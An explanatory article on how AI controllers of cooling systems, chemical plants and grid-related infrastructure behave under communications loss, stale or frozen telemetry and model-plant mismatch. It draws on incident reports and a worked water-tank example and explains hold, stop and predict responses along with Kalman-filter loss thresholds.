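# Testing AI-controlled infrastructure under communications loss, stale telemetry and model-plant mismatch

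## What does an AI controller depend on, and how can it degrade?

An AI controller is software that adjusts equipment such as pumps, valves, fans and chillers, using a rule or model learned from data. Data centres use these controllers for cooling, and a few chemical and gas plants use them for distillation and gas treatment. The controllers choose settings that engineers used to fix in advance or operators used to adjust by hand during a shift.

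Like other controllers, an AI controller depends on measurements from the plant (the equipment and process under control) and a way to send commands back. It also depends on the plant behaving roughly as it did in the training data. Any of these can fail while the software itself runs perfectly. The system is then in a degraded condition, meaning that communications, measurements or the model are worse than the designers allowed for. To test for degraded conditions, testers create them on purpose, somewhere safe, and watch what the equipment does.

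### Once round the loop

Server-room cooling is a good first example because *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) lists every signal involved. Sensors measure temperature and humidity in the aisles between the server racks. Others measure the air and water at each air-cooling unit, which uses cold water to chill the air it blows into the room. A network carries these measurements, known as telemetry, to the controller. For a typical room, the controller receives about 80 values every 2 to 5 minutes. It uses them to set a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, so a room with 11 units needs 22 commands. The network carries these commands to the actuators, the motors that turn the fans and move the valves. The air in the aisles then warms or cools, the sensors measure the change, and the cycle repeats.

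A water utility or a grid operator runs the same loop over much longer distances. Its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers telemetry from many sites and sends commands back to them. A single factory more often uses a distributed control system (DCS) for similar work. An AI controller seldom has its own wiring to the equipment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooling control, describes a typical arrangement in which the trained software takes live data from the building-management or SCADA system and sends checked actions to the hardware controllers over standard industrial protocols. The controller therefore inherits that system's delays and gaps, and whatever the system does to mask them.

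### Policies, models and advice

There are several places in this loop where learning can go, and they fail differently.

A policy is a learned rule that maps measurements directly to commands. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the rule to increase that reward. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy of this kind, trained on a physics-based simulator because trial and error in a live data centre could overheat the servers. Once trained, a simple policy like this makes no predictions. Training builds any error in the simulator into the rule, and the resulting commands do not reveal it.

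Model predictive control, or MPC, keeps the prediction in the loop. Here the learned part is a model, a function *f* that estimates the next state of the plant from the present state *x* and the command *u*:

*x*(next) = *f*(*x*, *u*)

The controller tries out many sequences of future commands on its model, discards those that break a limit and picks the cheapest of the rest. It applies only the first command, then takes new measurements and repeats the search at the next step. This corrects earlier prediction errors, provided that the new measurements are accurate. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes such a controller for data-centre cooling. It learned a linear model by making small, random and safe changes to the equipment, then used it to choose fan speeds and valve openings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits this line of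 work with a well-documented 17.9% cost reduction at Google.

An advisory system can contain either kind of learning, but a person carries out the command. Google began this way in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and Google moved to direct control. Direct control reduces operators' work but removes a check, because operators with time to think may notice that a recommendation makes no sense or that a reading has not changed all morning.

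Product names don't reliably show which arrangement is in use. Google's system is a standard example of reinforcement learning in industry, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of the confirmed cases because no public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao's own description reads much more like predictive control. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the system chose the one with the lowest energy use that met the safety constraints.

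### What stays underneath

Industrial control systems are arranged in layers. Joint guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, describes these layers using the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme for industrial networks. Level 0 consists of sensors and actuators. Level 1 contains the local controllers, small rugged computers that each regulate one process or machine. Level 2 contains SCADA, the DCS and the operators' screens, and level 3 contains site-wide systems.

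Most local controllers use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which corrects a command according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. A local controller typically acts every second or faster, so it makes hundreds of small corrections between the decisions of an AI controller that acts every few minutes. Protection devices are separate from both. An interlock blocks a dangerous combination of settings, a relief valve opens at a fixed pressure, and a protective relay disconnects a faulty power line. In good practice, these devices have their own sensors and no optimiser can overrule them.

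An AI controller sits above these systems, and the effect of losing it depends on what it controls directly. Some AI controllers write only setpoints, the target values that local controllers hold. If such a controller stops sending commands, the local loop keeps regulating, though its target may be out of date. If the AI sets the valve position itself, the valve stays where it was when the commands stopped.

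### Learned controllers now in service

In the air-cooled data centres that Meta described in 2024, a learned cooling policy sets only the target for supply airflow. A building-management system still runs the dampers, misting equipment and fans, with separate loops for temperature, humidity and airflow. Meta began the pilot in 2021 and reported average cuts of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water use at one pilot region, with temperatures always within specification. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (August 2026), the company has since scaled the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling instead.

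The controller at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, directly sets two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that the plant's DCS and its more advanced control software had both failed to automate these valves, so operators moved them by hand about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained a policy on a simulator of the column. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In early 2022, the policy ran the valves on its own for 35 days. During that run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could switch the policy off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

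ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023), and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that by 2026 it had been in routine service for more than four years. Fixed rules limit what the AI may do. Conventional control still handles alarms, interlocks and other safety systems, and operators can stop the AI at any time. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS Materials. Stopping it returns the column to normal DCS operation, in which a person used to adjust these two valves four times an hour. This fallback works only as long as people at the plant remember how to do that.

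A larger and newer case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, directly and autonomously according to Yokogawa (2025). Yokogawa does not name the valves or setpoints that the agents may change, but says it connected them to the existing production control system in order to use the plant's safety functions. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. The evaluation was still under way as of October 2025.

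In a research deployment at a commercial data centre, Zhan and colleagues had their policy set fan speeds and valves directly over 2,000 hours of experiments. They report energy savings of 14 to 21% and no breach of a safety limit. Google's current practice is less clear. Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and advisory body, lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among the operators that already embed AI-driven control in their cooling, but that description could cover either policies or MPC.

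Nearly all of this evidence comes from owners and suppliers, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can expect. Long service is evidence that a controller copes with ordinary weather, load and feedstock, but it shows little about how the controller handles a broken link or a stuck sensor unless one occurred and someone recorded it. Neither Meta's 2024 account nor the Control Global article describes a trial of either fault.

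### A tank with invented numbers

Real plants have too many signals to work through by hand, so the example here is a single water tank. The tank and all its numbers are invented.

A sensor measures the water level and sends it over a network to a controller, which sets the inflow. The controller acts every 5 minutes, and each 5-minute interval is one step. Customers draw water at a constant rate that lowers the level by 0.20 m per step. The tank overflows at 1.0 m above the target level and is empty at 2.0 m below it. The controller follows one rule, with inflow expressed as the rise in level that it would cause in one step:

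inflow = 0.20 m − 0.5 × (measured level − target level)

The 0.20 m replaces what customers take. The other term corrects half of the measured deviation from target. When the level is more than 0.40 m above target, the formula gives a negative number, which means the controller opens a drain.

If everything works and the level starts 0.40 m too high, the rule gives an inflow of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. Customers draw 0.20 m, so the deviation falls to 0.20 m. At the next step, the inflow is 0.10 m and demand is 0.20 m, so the deviation falls to 0.10 m. The deviation halves every 5 minutes, whether the level starts too high or too low.

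This rule serves as a policy, taking one measurement and returning one command. A trained policy would use a neural network instead, which nobody could check by eye. The tank also has an obvious model, in which the next level equals the present level plus the inflow minus 0.20 m. An MPC controller would use a learned version of that model to search for good commands.

### How the loop degrades

**Communications loss** means that measurements or commands do not arrive, whether for one message or for a long outage. A controller with a clock can detect a missing measurement, since a reading due at 10:05 is not there at 10:06. It cannot tell from the missing reading alone whether the network or sensor has failed or the whole site has lost power. A lost command is harder to detect. Unless the actuator is expected to confirm each command, the controller has no sign of trouble until later measurements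 show that the plant did not respond. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the AI and the data centre among their safety measures. Their controller ran in the cloud, so every measurement and command had to cross the network.

**Stale telemetry** is measurement data that is too old for the decision it informs. A measurement's age is the time since the sensor took it, and the tolerable age depends on the plant. Ten minutes may be harmless for a large reservoir but is far too long for the frequency of a power grid. A controller can calculate the age if each measurement is time-stamped at the plant and the clocks at both ends agree. If an intermediate system instead stamps the message on arrival, the controller cannot tell how old the measurement is.

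A frozen value is harder to detect because it keeps arriving on schedule, perhaps with a correct time stamp, after it has stopped following the plant. In the tank, a level sensor stuck exactly at target produces the same readings as perfect control. The fault can't be identified from any single message, so detection requires a second sensor or some knowledge of how much a healthy reading should vary.

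**Model-plant mismatch** is the difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does under the same command. It can arise when pumps wear, pipes foul or owners replace equipment, and engineers call it drift when it appears or grows during operation. The controller receives no message about the mismatch and can at best infer it from the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted value at one step. An MPC controller already makes this prediction and only has to store it, but a policy needs a separate model running alongside it to make one. A large residual can also have other causes, since a faulty level sensor can produce the same value as a worn pump.

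Mismatch can also undermine protections that seem independent of it. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes live trials in two commercial buildings where a learned agent recommended cooling setpoints and handed control back to the existing system when it found no safe action. A cautious margin on the predictions kept conditions within limits, but only if the prediction model was right. Zhan and colleagues point out that the records of a real data centre cover a narrow range of conditions because conventional controllers produced them. Optimisation adds to the difficulty, because a learned controller saves energy by choosing settings that those controllers did not, and so tends to move towards the conditions where it has the least data.

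These conditions can also hide one another. During an outage, the controller receives no new measurements, so it cannot compute a residual. If a pump starts to fail during the outage, the controller cannot detect it until the link comes back.

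## What has happened when real infrastructure lost communications or good data?

Investigators have published detailed accounts of electricity companies losing communications and good data. In the incidents described below, people and conventional control software ran the plants. The faults arose in communication links, clocks, databases and models, which an AI controller would also depend on.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

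During a spell of frost and snowstorms, sabotage cut communications between at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and the local distribution grid operators. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber-security teams, traces the loss to damaged remote terminal units, the substation computers that send measurements to the grid operator and receive its commands. The operators could no longer control the farms remotely. These substations usually have no staff, and at some of them the attack also wrecked the computer that displays local conditions.

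The farms kept generating electricity. Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on grid stability, and analyses indicated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. Local equipment kept working without remote supervision, as it should in a layered design. In two cases, however, the damage reached protection and control relays, which shut down and would not restart. The attackers also made communication devices at every site unreachable over the network, apparently to slow repairs.

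Continued generation was a good outcome because nobody needed the farms to do anything else that day. If the grid had needed less power, the operators could not have reduced the farms' output remotely. A test could expose this weakness by disabling the remote terminal units at several farms for hours, then having the grid operator request a cut in output by whatever means remain. Unplugging one farm for ten minutes would miss it.

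In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* identified a second affected heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At about 7:00 on the morning of the incident, the plant's controllers stopped, along with a steam turbine and the process water treatment system. The operators knew at once that the plant had stopped, but not why. Contractors were doing maintenance on site, so the company assumed they had made a mistake, and it reported the event for information only.

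Recovery began at about 7:30. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the control programs, which kept the outage short, and no customers lost heat or electricity. But the reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. A drill that gave staff an ambiguous shutdown, and checked whether they saved the logs and questioned the obvious explanation before restarting, would have exposed the weakness. An ordinary restoration drill would have missed it because the backups worked.

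### Links that looked healthy

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main power grid, publishes short "lessons learned" from incidents without naming the companies. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a summary by the large American grid operator PJM, covers three failures of the links between control centres. Each time, staff lost data in their energy management system, the SCADA-based software they use to watch and run the grid.

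In the first case, maintenance on a backup power supply disabled a firewall. The encrypted connection between the two centres stayed up, but an addressing fault stopped data from passing through it. In the third, a degraded line carried traffic in only one direction, and servers that appeared to be working were sending nothing. Checking only whether the connection was up or the server was running would have missed these faults.

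In the second, worse case, two communication servers each took the primary role after a connection between control centres failed, a condition engineers call split-brain. Normally, a standby server takes over only if the primary fails. The two servers' databases diverged, and staff had to restart the energy management system from cold.

Split-brain can happen because a server that stops receiving messages from its partner cannot distinguish a failed partner from a failed link. Suppose two copies of the controller run the tank from the previous section. Copy A has a current measurement showing the level 0.40 m below target, so it commands an inflow of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 m. Copy B lost its data when the level was 0.40 m above target and still commands zero. If the pump follows the last command it receives, the level rises by 0.20 m with A's command and falls by 0.20 m with B's. A common remedy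 is to add a third server and let a server act as primary only if it can reach a majority of the three. PJM's summary also recommends redundancy across several servers and more robust heartbeats, the regular messages that confirm a server is working.

Staff moved to alternate centres while suppliers investigated, and the software supplier issued a patch. The summary reports no damage to the grid and gives no recovery times. To reproduce the three faults, testers would have had to block traffic in one direction, keep the connection up while discarding its contents, or cut the link between two running servers and then restore it, depending on the fault. Switching a server off would not have reproduced any of them.

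NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a company that received intermittent data and lost monitoring for more than 30 minutes because of an incomplete handover between paired firewalls. PJM (2023) advised testing all critical functions on redundant systems, especially when the system is not fully healthy. Such tests can also cause problems. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes a failover exercise after which traffic saturated the link between a control centre and its data centre, and staff could not monitor or control their part of the grid.

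### A clock 1,024 weeks behind

Another company lost monitoring and control while replacing a GPS clock (Dajewski, 2025, *NERC Lessons Learned*). One clock in the control network had already failed and nobody had replaced it, so the system depended on a single clock, which then failed too. An alarm alerted staff, who diagnosed the fault over two days and fitted a replacement on the third. Workstations then began to show different times. On the fourth day, staff forced the servers to use the new clock, and the monitoring and control connections dropped.

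The new clock was 1,024 weeks behind, or about 19.6 years. The size of the error suggests a known problem with how GPS counts weeks. The traditional GPS signal encodes the week as a ten-bit number, which runs from 0 to 1,023 and then restarts, so a receiver that miscounts the restarts by one is off by exactly 1,024 weeks. The day of the week and the time of day can still look right. Staff restored service by disconnecting the clock and reconfiguring the servers. Dajewski doesn't say how long the outage lasted and doesn't report any effect on the grid.

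The same fault could be hard for an automatic controller to detect. Suppose the tank's controller rejects any measurement more than 10 minutes old. If the controller's clock is 1,024 weeks slow, a fresh measurement appears to come from the future, with an age of about minus 19.6 years. That is less than 10 minutes, so the controller accepts the measurement. It would also accept one taken last week. If the slow clock is at the tank instead, every measurement appears to be about 19.6 years old and the controller rejects them all.

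Staff can do the necessary test with little effort by comparing a replacement clock's date, as well as its time, with an independent source before connecting it to live servers. According to Dajewski's summary of the lesson, NERC also recommends testing the systems that depend on each clock. For an AI controller, that would mean feeding it time stamps from the distant past and the future.

### Two versions of the same grid

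Grid operators never measure the whole grid directly. Their meters are scattered and slightly inaccurate, and some readings contradict others. A state estimator is software that computes the most consistent picture from all of them. In the usual method, it searches for the grid state *x* that minimises

Σ [(measured value − value implied by *x*) / expected error]²

Suppose meters at a junction show 100 MW flowing in and 60 MW and 45 MW flowing out. Power does not accumulate at a junction, so the readings disagree by 5 MW. If the meters are equally reliable, the estimator spreads the error evenly and estimates about 101.7 MW flowing in, with 58.3 MW and 43.3 MW flowing out. Contingency analysis then uses that estimate to calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed.

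The estimator also needs data on which switches are open, because they determine how the grid is connected. It can tolerate a few megawatts of meter error, but a wrong switch position changes the equations it solves. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a failure of this kind. One company received its neighbours' data through two groups of servers, a primary and a backup. When data from the primary looked suspect, the estimator switched to the backup, whose database was corrupted. The database's index had shifted, so values appeared under the wrong labels. Hundreds of devices seemed to change state at once, and parts of the grid appeared to be cut off. The backup data then looked suspect too, so the estimator returned to the primary, and hundreds of points changed again.

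Staff realised that the estimator had no valid solution. They asked their reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wider region, to watch for dangerous line failures. They used a simpler tool for their own checks. The grid was unaffected, and operators could still see and control their equipment through SCADA. To remove the false islands, staff disabled some outside data feeds and manually set the affected devices to closed. Rebooting the backup servers fixed the database, though nobody established how the corruption happened. The report gives no duration for the incident.

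A failover test that checked only whether the backup was running would have missed the shifted index, but comparing the same few hundred values from both groups of servers would have exposed it. This failure was obvious, whereas another estimator listed in NERC's guide kept producing solutions from power measurements that had stopped updating.

### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US–Canadian investigation found that the regional coordinator's state estimator had not been running properly for most of the afternoon. It had produced a poor solution because it did not have the correct status of one line. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs while fixing the problem, then forgot to switch them back on. When colleagues noticed, the wrong status for a second line prevented the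 estimator from reaching a solution, and it returned to normal only minutes before the final cascade.

At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, the alarm software had failed without operators realising, so they did not grasp what was happening as lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Some areas of the United States waited four days for power. The company also split its work between control centres. According to a course text by Layton, one handled generation, including the response when a generating unit tripped at 13:31, while another monitored the transmission system. Testers could have checked whether staff would notice a failed estimator or failed alarm software by stopping either one during a drill and timing how long they took to notice.

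Several of the same factors were present in Wyoming more than two decades later. On 13 November 2025, a planned outage of one 500 kV line triggered a disturbance there, according to *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a joint investigation by NERC and WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid. The utility, PacifiCorp, had an automatic scheme that cut wind generation if one of its large lines failed. Following its normal practice, PacifiCorp raised the scheme's threshold before switching to prevent an accidental trip, which effectively disarmed the scheme. The safety of the operation then depended on PacifiCorp's contingency analysis.

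That analysis showed no problem because the model was wrong. Generators support voltage by supplying reactive power, up to a limit. In PacifiCorp's model, 43% of the units had no working limit, so they supplied whatever the calculation needed. Even with this unrealistic support, the model put the voltage at an important 500 kV substation at only 450 kV. That should have raised an alarm, but nobody had enabled it when the equipment entered service in 2020. The plan was also out of date because staff had studied the outage for 8:00, but a delay moved it past noon, when forecasts showed at least 1,000 MW more wind power on the system.

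The regional coordinator, RC West, saw low-voltage warnings, but its staff doubted the results because its analysis had failed to solve about 64 times in the same area over the previous two months without any real danger. The neighbouring coordinator, SPP, saw nothing wrong because its model still had the automatic scheme armed. Meanwhile, a telecommunications outage was impairing PacifiCorp's state estimator in southern Utah, and at 12:20 the data that RC West received from SPP stopped changing.

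PacifiCorp opened the line at 12:43. The voltage fell to about 138 kV in less than 0.4 seconds, and within six seconds the region had lost 33 transmission lines, about 4,850 MW of generation and supply to about 250,000 customers. Protective relays worked as designed, but no person could have acted in time. Data from the link stayed flat for 64 minutes. Losing this data, combined with the large number of changes, stopped RC West's state estimator for 32 minutes. The coordinator initially saw no need to start its restoration plan. One utility did not notice at first that a neighbour had re-energised its network, partly because its screens showed whether a line was live based on switch positions alone.

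Most customers had power again within 9.5 hours. One generator was severely damaged during the restoration and was still out of service when the report appeared in June 2026. Two desk checks could have exposed the main weaknesses. One was to compare each generator's limits in the model with its test records, and the other was to enter a low voltage and see whether the alarm sounded. Neither would have covered the loss of data during the recovery, which needed a drill with the link down and the grid already in an emergency.

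### How long and how often?

Two of NERC's telecommunications cases lasted much longer than the 64 minutes in Wyoming. NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) describes a company that was moving its data circuits between control centres late in the evening when its telecoms supplier's network failed. The company lost data from most substations for about eight hours and had to call staff in to key sites. In a case from the 2023 lessons in NERC's guide, several substations lost communications for eleven and a half hours because a fibre-optic route failed while its microwave alternative was out of service for planned work. In a shorter case, a backup control centre lost its energy management system and internet telephones for 25 minutes.

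These durations matter when choosing how long a test should last. If the tank's inflow stopped with the level on target, the tank would be empty after 50 minutes. A half-hour test would end before then, but the Wyoming link failure lasted longer than 50 minutes.

Any count of such outages depends heavily on the reporting rules. According to NERC, the standard in force since April 2019 requires a report when a staffed control centre completely loses monitoring or control for 30 continuous minutes or more. The 25-minute outage was too short to qualify. The 2020 estimator failure would not qualify either, because SCADA kept working, though a separate NERC process collects such partial losses. The security specialist Joe Weiss complains in Control (2025) that NERC did not identify the control-centre and clock failures as cyber incidents, so utilities' security teams may never hear of them. NERC's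 *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two more cases in June 2026, on a SCADA failover and a loss of telecommunications.

### What carries over to an AI controller?

The closest parallel to an AI controller in these records is automatic generation control, conventional software that continually adjusts power stations to balance supply and demand. In another 2023 lesson in NERC's guide, an error occurred when a company converted its grid model during a routine quarterly update. The software then sent invalid setpoints to the company's generators. Staff noticed because the area control error, which measures the imbalance between planned and actual power flows, moved outside its normal range. Running the old and new models in parallel on the same data, before either could send commands, would probably have exposed the error.

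Incidents like these are good evidence of which faults to reproduce in tests. Faults such as a one-way link or a shifted database index arise before the data reach the controller, so an AI controller could receive the same bad inputs. The incidents are weaker evidence of how well a proposed test would have worked, because it is easy to design a test after the event. In one case in NERC's guide, a flaw in antivirus software froze a company's live control servers but had not shown up on its test servers, which handled far less file traffic.

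Conventional incidents also cannot show what a learned controller would do with the bad data. In the 2020 case, the estimator could not reconcile its inputs and produced no valid solution, which alerted the staff. A neural-network policy normally returns a command for any set of numbers it receives, even if hundreds of readings are mislabeled. In Wyoming, the faulty analysis went to people who controlled the switch, and RC West telephoned PacifiCorp 23 minutes before the collapse to ask about its plans. The call did not prevent the blackout, but an AI controller with direct authority might act without such a conversation.

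## What does communications loss do to a controller?

When a network loses a message, the pump still needs a setting for the next five minutes. If the message was a measurement, the AI controller must choose a command without a current level reading. If it was a command, the AI controller has already chosen, and what the pump does depends on how engineers configured it or the local controller beside it. A link can fail in only one direction, as in one of the control-centre cases above, so testers have to create the two losses separately.

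### Lost measurements and lost commands

Mesquita and Hespanha represent the two losses as two random switches:

*x*[*k*+1] = *A* · *x*[*k*] + *ν*[*k*] · *B* · *u*[*k*] + noise

*y*[*k*] = *θ*[*k*] · *C* · *x*[*k*] + noise

Here *x* is the state of the plant at step *k*, *u* is the command and *y* is the measurement. *A* describes how the plant changes by itself, *B* describes how it responds to commands, and *C* describes what the sensors measure. The switch *ν* is 1 when a command arrives and 0 when it does not, and *θ* is the equivalent switch for measurements.

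The controller normally knows *θ*, but it learns *ν* only if the actuator confirms each command. Even then, the confirmation may show only that the command arrived, not that the valve moved.

Suppose the tank is 0.40 m above target and the pump is delivering its normal 0.20 m per step. The controller commands zero inflow, but the network loses the command and the pump keeps running. The level stays 0.40 m above target, while the controller's model predicts 0.20 m. The next measurement would correct the model's estimate. If measurements stop too, the estimate remains 0.20 m too low for the rest of the outage, even if every later command gets through.

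A lost measurement causes a different problem for a learned policy, because a neural network needs a number for every input and the surrounding software has to fill the gap. Repeating the last reading makes a simple policy repeat its last command. Substituting a zero can be much worse. In the tank, a zero is harmless if the software measures the level relative to target, because the policy then commands the normal 0.20 m. If the software measures from the bottom of the tank, zero means empty, or 2.0 m below target. The policy then commands 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.20 m of inflow, and a pump able to deliver that would fill the tank to the brim in one step. A tester can find this fault in minutes by deleting one reading and checking the next command.

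### Hold, stop or predict

When messages are lost, a plant can hold the last command, stop, or continue on a prediction. The table shows how each response affects the tank if all measurements stop just after the controller has acted. The prediction uses the tank's model, in which customers always draw 0.20 m per step.

| Response | On target, demand falls to 0.15 m | On target, demand stays at 0.20 m | 0.40 m above target, demand stays at 0.20 m |
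|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Overflows after 100 minutes | Stays on target | Empties after 60 minutes |
| Stop the pump | Empties after about 67 minutes | Empties after 50 minutes | Empties after 60 minutes |
| Continue on the model | Overflows after 100 minutes | Stays on target | Returns to target |

If demand falls to 0.15 m per step while the pump holds at 0.20 m, the level rises by 0.05 m per step and reaches the overflow, 1.0 m above, in 20 steps. If the pump stops at normal demand, the tank lasts only 10 steps (50 minutes). Stopping the pump therefore gives operators half as long to react here, even though it sounds more cautious.

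The last column shows the danger of holding a temporary command. The controller had cut the inflow to zero to bring a high level down, and holding that command drains the tank. Predicting the level avoids this because the controller calculates that it has fallen and restores the inflow. Prediction can't account for a change in demand, though, because the model has no information about it.

No row is safe in every column, and the ranking changes on other plants. Shutting off the fuel to a burner is usually safe, but stopping the fans in a full server room is not. The safe response depends on which limit the plant is nearer to, how quickly it approaches that limit and how much harm crossing it would cause.

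Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared two of these responses mathematically for lost commands. His "zero" does not mean switching the pump off. The equations measure everything from the normal operating point, so on the tank a zero input would be the usual 0.20 m of inflow. One of his examples is a plant in which any deviation grows by 20% per step without control, and the network loses each command with probability *ν*. If control effort costs nothing, the total squared deviation from a starting deviation of 1 is

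1 / (1 − 1.44*ν*) when a lost command becomes zero, and

(1 − 1.44*ν*²) / (1 − 1.44*ν*)² when the actuator holds the last command.

If half of the commands are lost, applying zero input scores about 3.6 and repeating the last command scores about 8.2, where lower is better. Zero does much better because the controller in this example sends large corrections, and an actuator that repeats a large correction overshoots. The result reverses when control effort is heavily penalized and losses are rare. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the last one is a good substitute for the next. Schenato concludes that neither response is always better, even on a plant with a single variable.

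Prediction can also take place at the actuator. An MPC controller already plans several commands ahead, so it can send the whole plan in one message. If later messages fail to arrive, the actuator carries out the remaining commands. For the tank starting 0.40 m high, the message would contain inflows of 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.175 m and so on. This protects against lost commands as well as lost measurements, but only for the length of the plan, after which the actuator needs another response. The drawback in normal operation is that longer messages take more time to deliver and are more likely to contain errors, as *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) points out.

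A simple policy does not plan or predict. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes two ways to give such a policy a memory. Developers can add recent measurements and commands to its inputs, or they can use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. Learning slows as the added history gets longer, and recurrent networks are harder to train. Either kind of memory could let a policy use what it was doing before a communications gap, but only if developers include such gaps in its training.

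### How many measurements are enough?

For some plants, theory gives the exact minimum share of measurements that must arrive to keep the expected estimation error bounded. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied this problem for networks that lose measurements at random in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004). A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a plant's state, predicts the next state from a model and corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives. If none arrives, the filter keeps the prediction.

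The simplest case is a plant with one variable:

*x*[*k*+1] = *a* · *x*[*k*] + noise

If *a* is greater than 1, the plant is unstable, meaning that deviations grow by themselves. Errors in the estimate grow too. With *a* = 1.2, an uncorrected error grows about sixfold in 10 steps and 38-fold in 20.

Let *P* be the average squared error of the prediction, *q* the average squared size of the noise added at each step, and *λ* the probability that a measurement arrives. Assume for now that measurements are perfect. There are two possibilities at each step:

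- With probability *λ*, a measurement arrives and removes the error. The next prediction is wrong only by the new noise, so its average squared error is *q*.
- With probability 1 − *λ*, nothing arrives. The error is multiplied by *a*, so its square is multiplied by *a*², and the new noise adds *q*.

Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

*P*(next) = *λq* + (1 − *λ*)(*a*²*P* + *q*) = (1 − *λ*)*a*²*P* + *q*

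Each step therefore multiplies the old average by (1 − *λ*)*a*² and adds a fixed amount. The average settles at a finite value only if the multiplier is less than 1, which means

*λ* > 1 − 1/*a*²

Imperfect measurements don't change this threshold. After a correction, the squared error is no larger than the measurement's, so measurement error adds a limited amount at each step and doesn't affect the multiplier.

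With *a* = 1.2, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31%. The average squared error settles at about 1.2*q* if 90% of measurements arrive, 3.6*q* if half arrive and nearly 16*q* if 35% arrive. At 30%, the multiplier is 0.70 × 1.44 = 1.008 and the average squared error grows without limit. In a simulation of a plant with a threshold of 36%, Sinopoli and colleagues found that raising the arrival probability from just below the threshold to just above it cut the error by about three orders of magnitude.

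Even when the average squared error has no limit, someone who watched the estimate for an hour might see nothing wrong, because a few long gaps between measurements dominate the average. At 30% arrival, a given sequence of 10 steps has a 2.8% chance of containing no measurement, but such a gap multiplies the squared error by about 38. Longer gaps are rarer, but the error grows slightly faster than their probability falls.

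The same limit applies to lost commands in Schenato's one-variable plant. Whether the actuator holds its last input or goes to zero when a command is lost, the plant can be stable only if the probability of losing a command is below 1/*a*², which is about 69% for *a* = 1.2.

The minimum probability is harder to find when the plant has several variables. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that it exists, but Mo and Sinopoli later noted in *A Characterization of the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the proof gave only upper and lower bounds for the general case. Park and Sahai worked out the exact value in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*. They also showed that the simple formula applies again if measurements are taken at slightly irregular times, with *a* as the growth rate of the fastest-growing part of the plant.

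The tank has *a* = 1, because an error in the estimated level neither grows nor shrinks by itself. The formula then gives a threshold of zero, so the average error stays finite if any fixed share of measurements arrives, however small. The tank can still overflow, because a finite average error may exceed the 1.0 m between the target and the overflow. It can also overflow after a lasting change in demand, because the theory assumes noise that averages out over time. If demand varied randomly by about 0.05 m per step, the level would typically drift by 0.05 × √20, or 0.22 m, in 20 steps, but if demand stayed 0.05 m per step below normal, the level would rise by 1.0 m in the same period.

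### Why average loss misleads

The proof above assumes that the network loses each message independently. If the tank's network loses 10% of measurements this way, the chance of losing 20 particular measurements in a row is 0.1 to the power of 20, or one in a hundred billion billion. At one measurement every 5 minutes, a gap that long would occur about once in a million billion years.

Now suppose the network still loses 10% on average, but in outages. Each outage has a 5% chance of ending at every step, so outage lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 20 steps. The probability that an outage lasts at least 20 steps is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, because it must continue through the first 19 steps. An average loss of 10% means that working periods last 180 steps on average, so there are about 525 outages a year. Around 200 of them last 100 minutes or more, long enough for the tank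 to overflow if demand has dropped and the pump is holding its last command. About 63% of all outages last at least 50 minutes, long enough to empty the tank if the pump stops.

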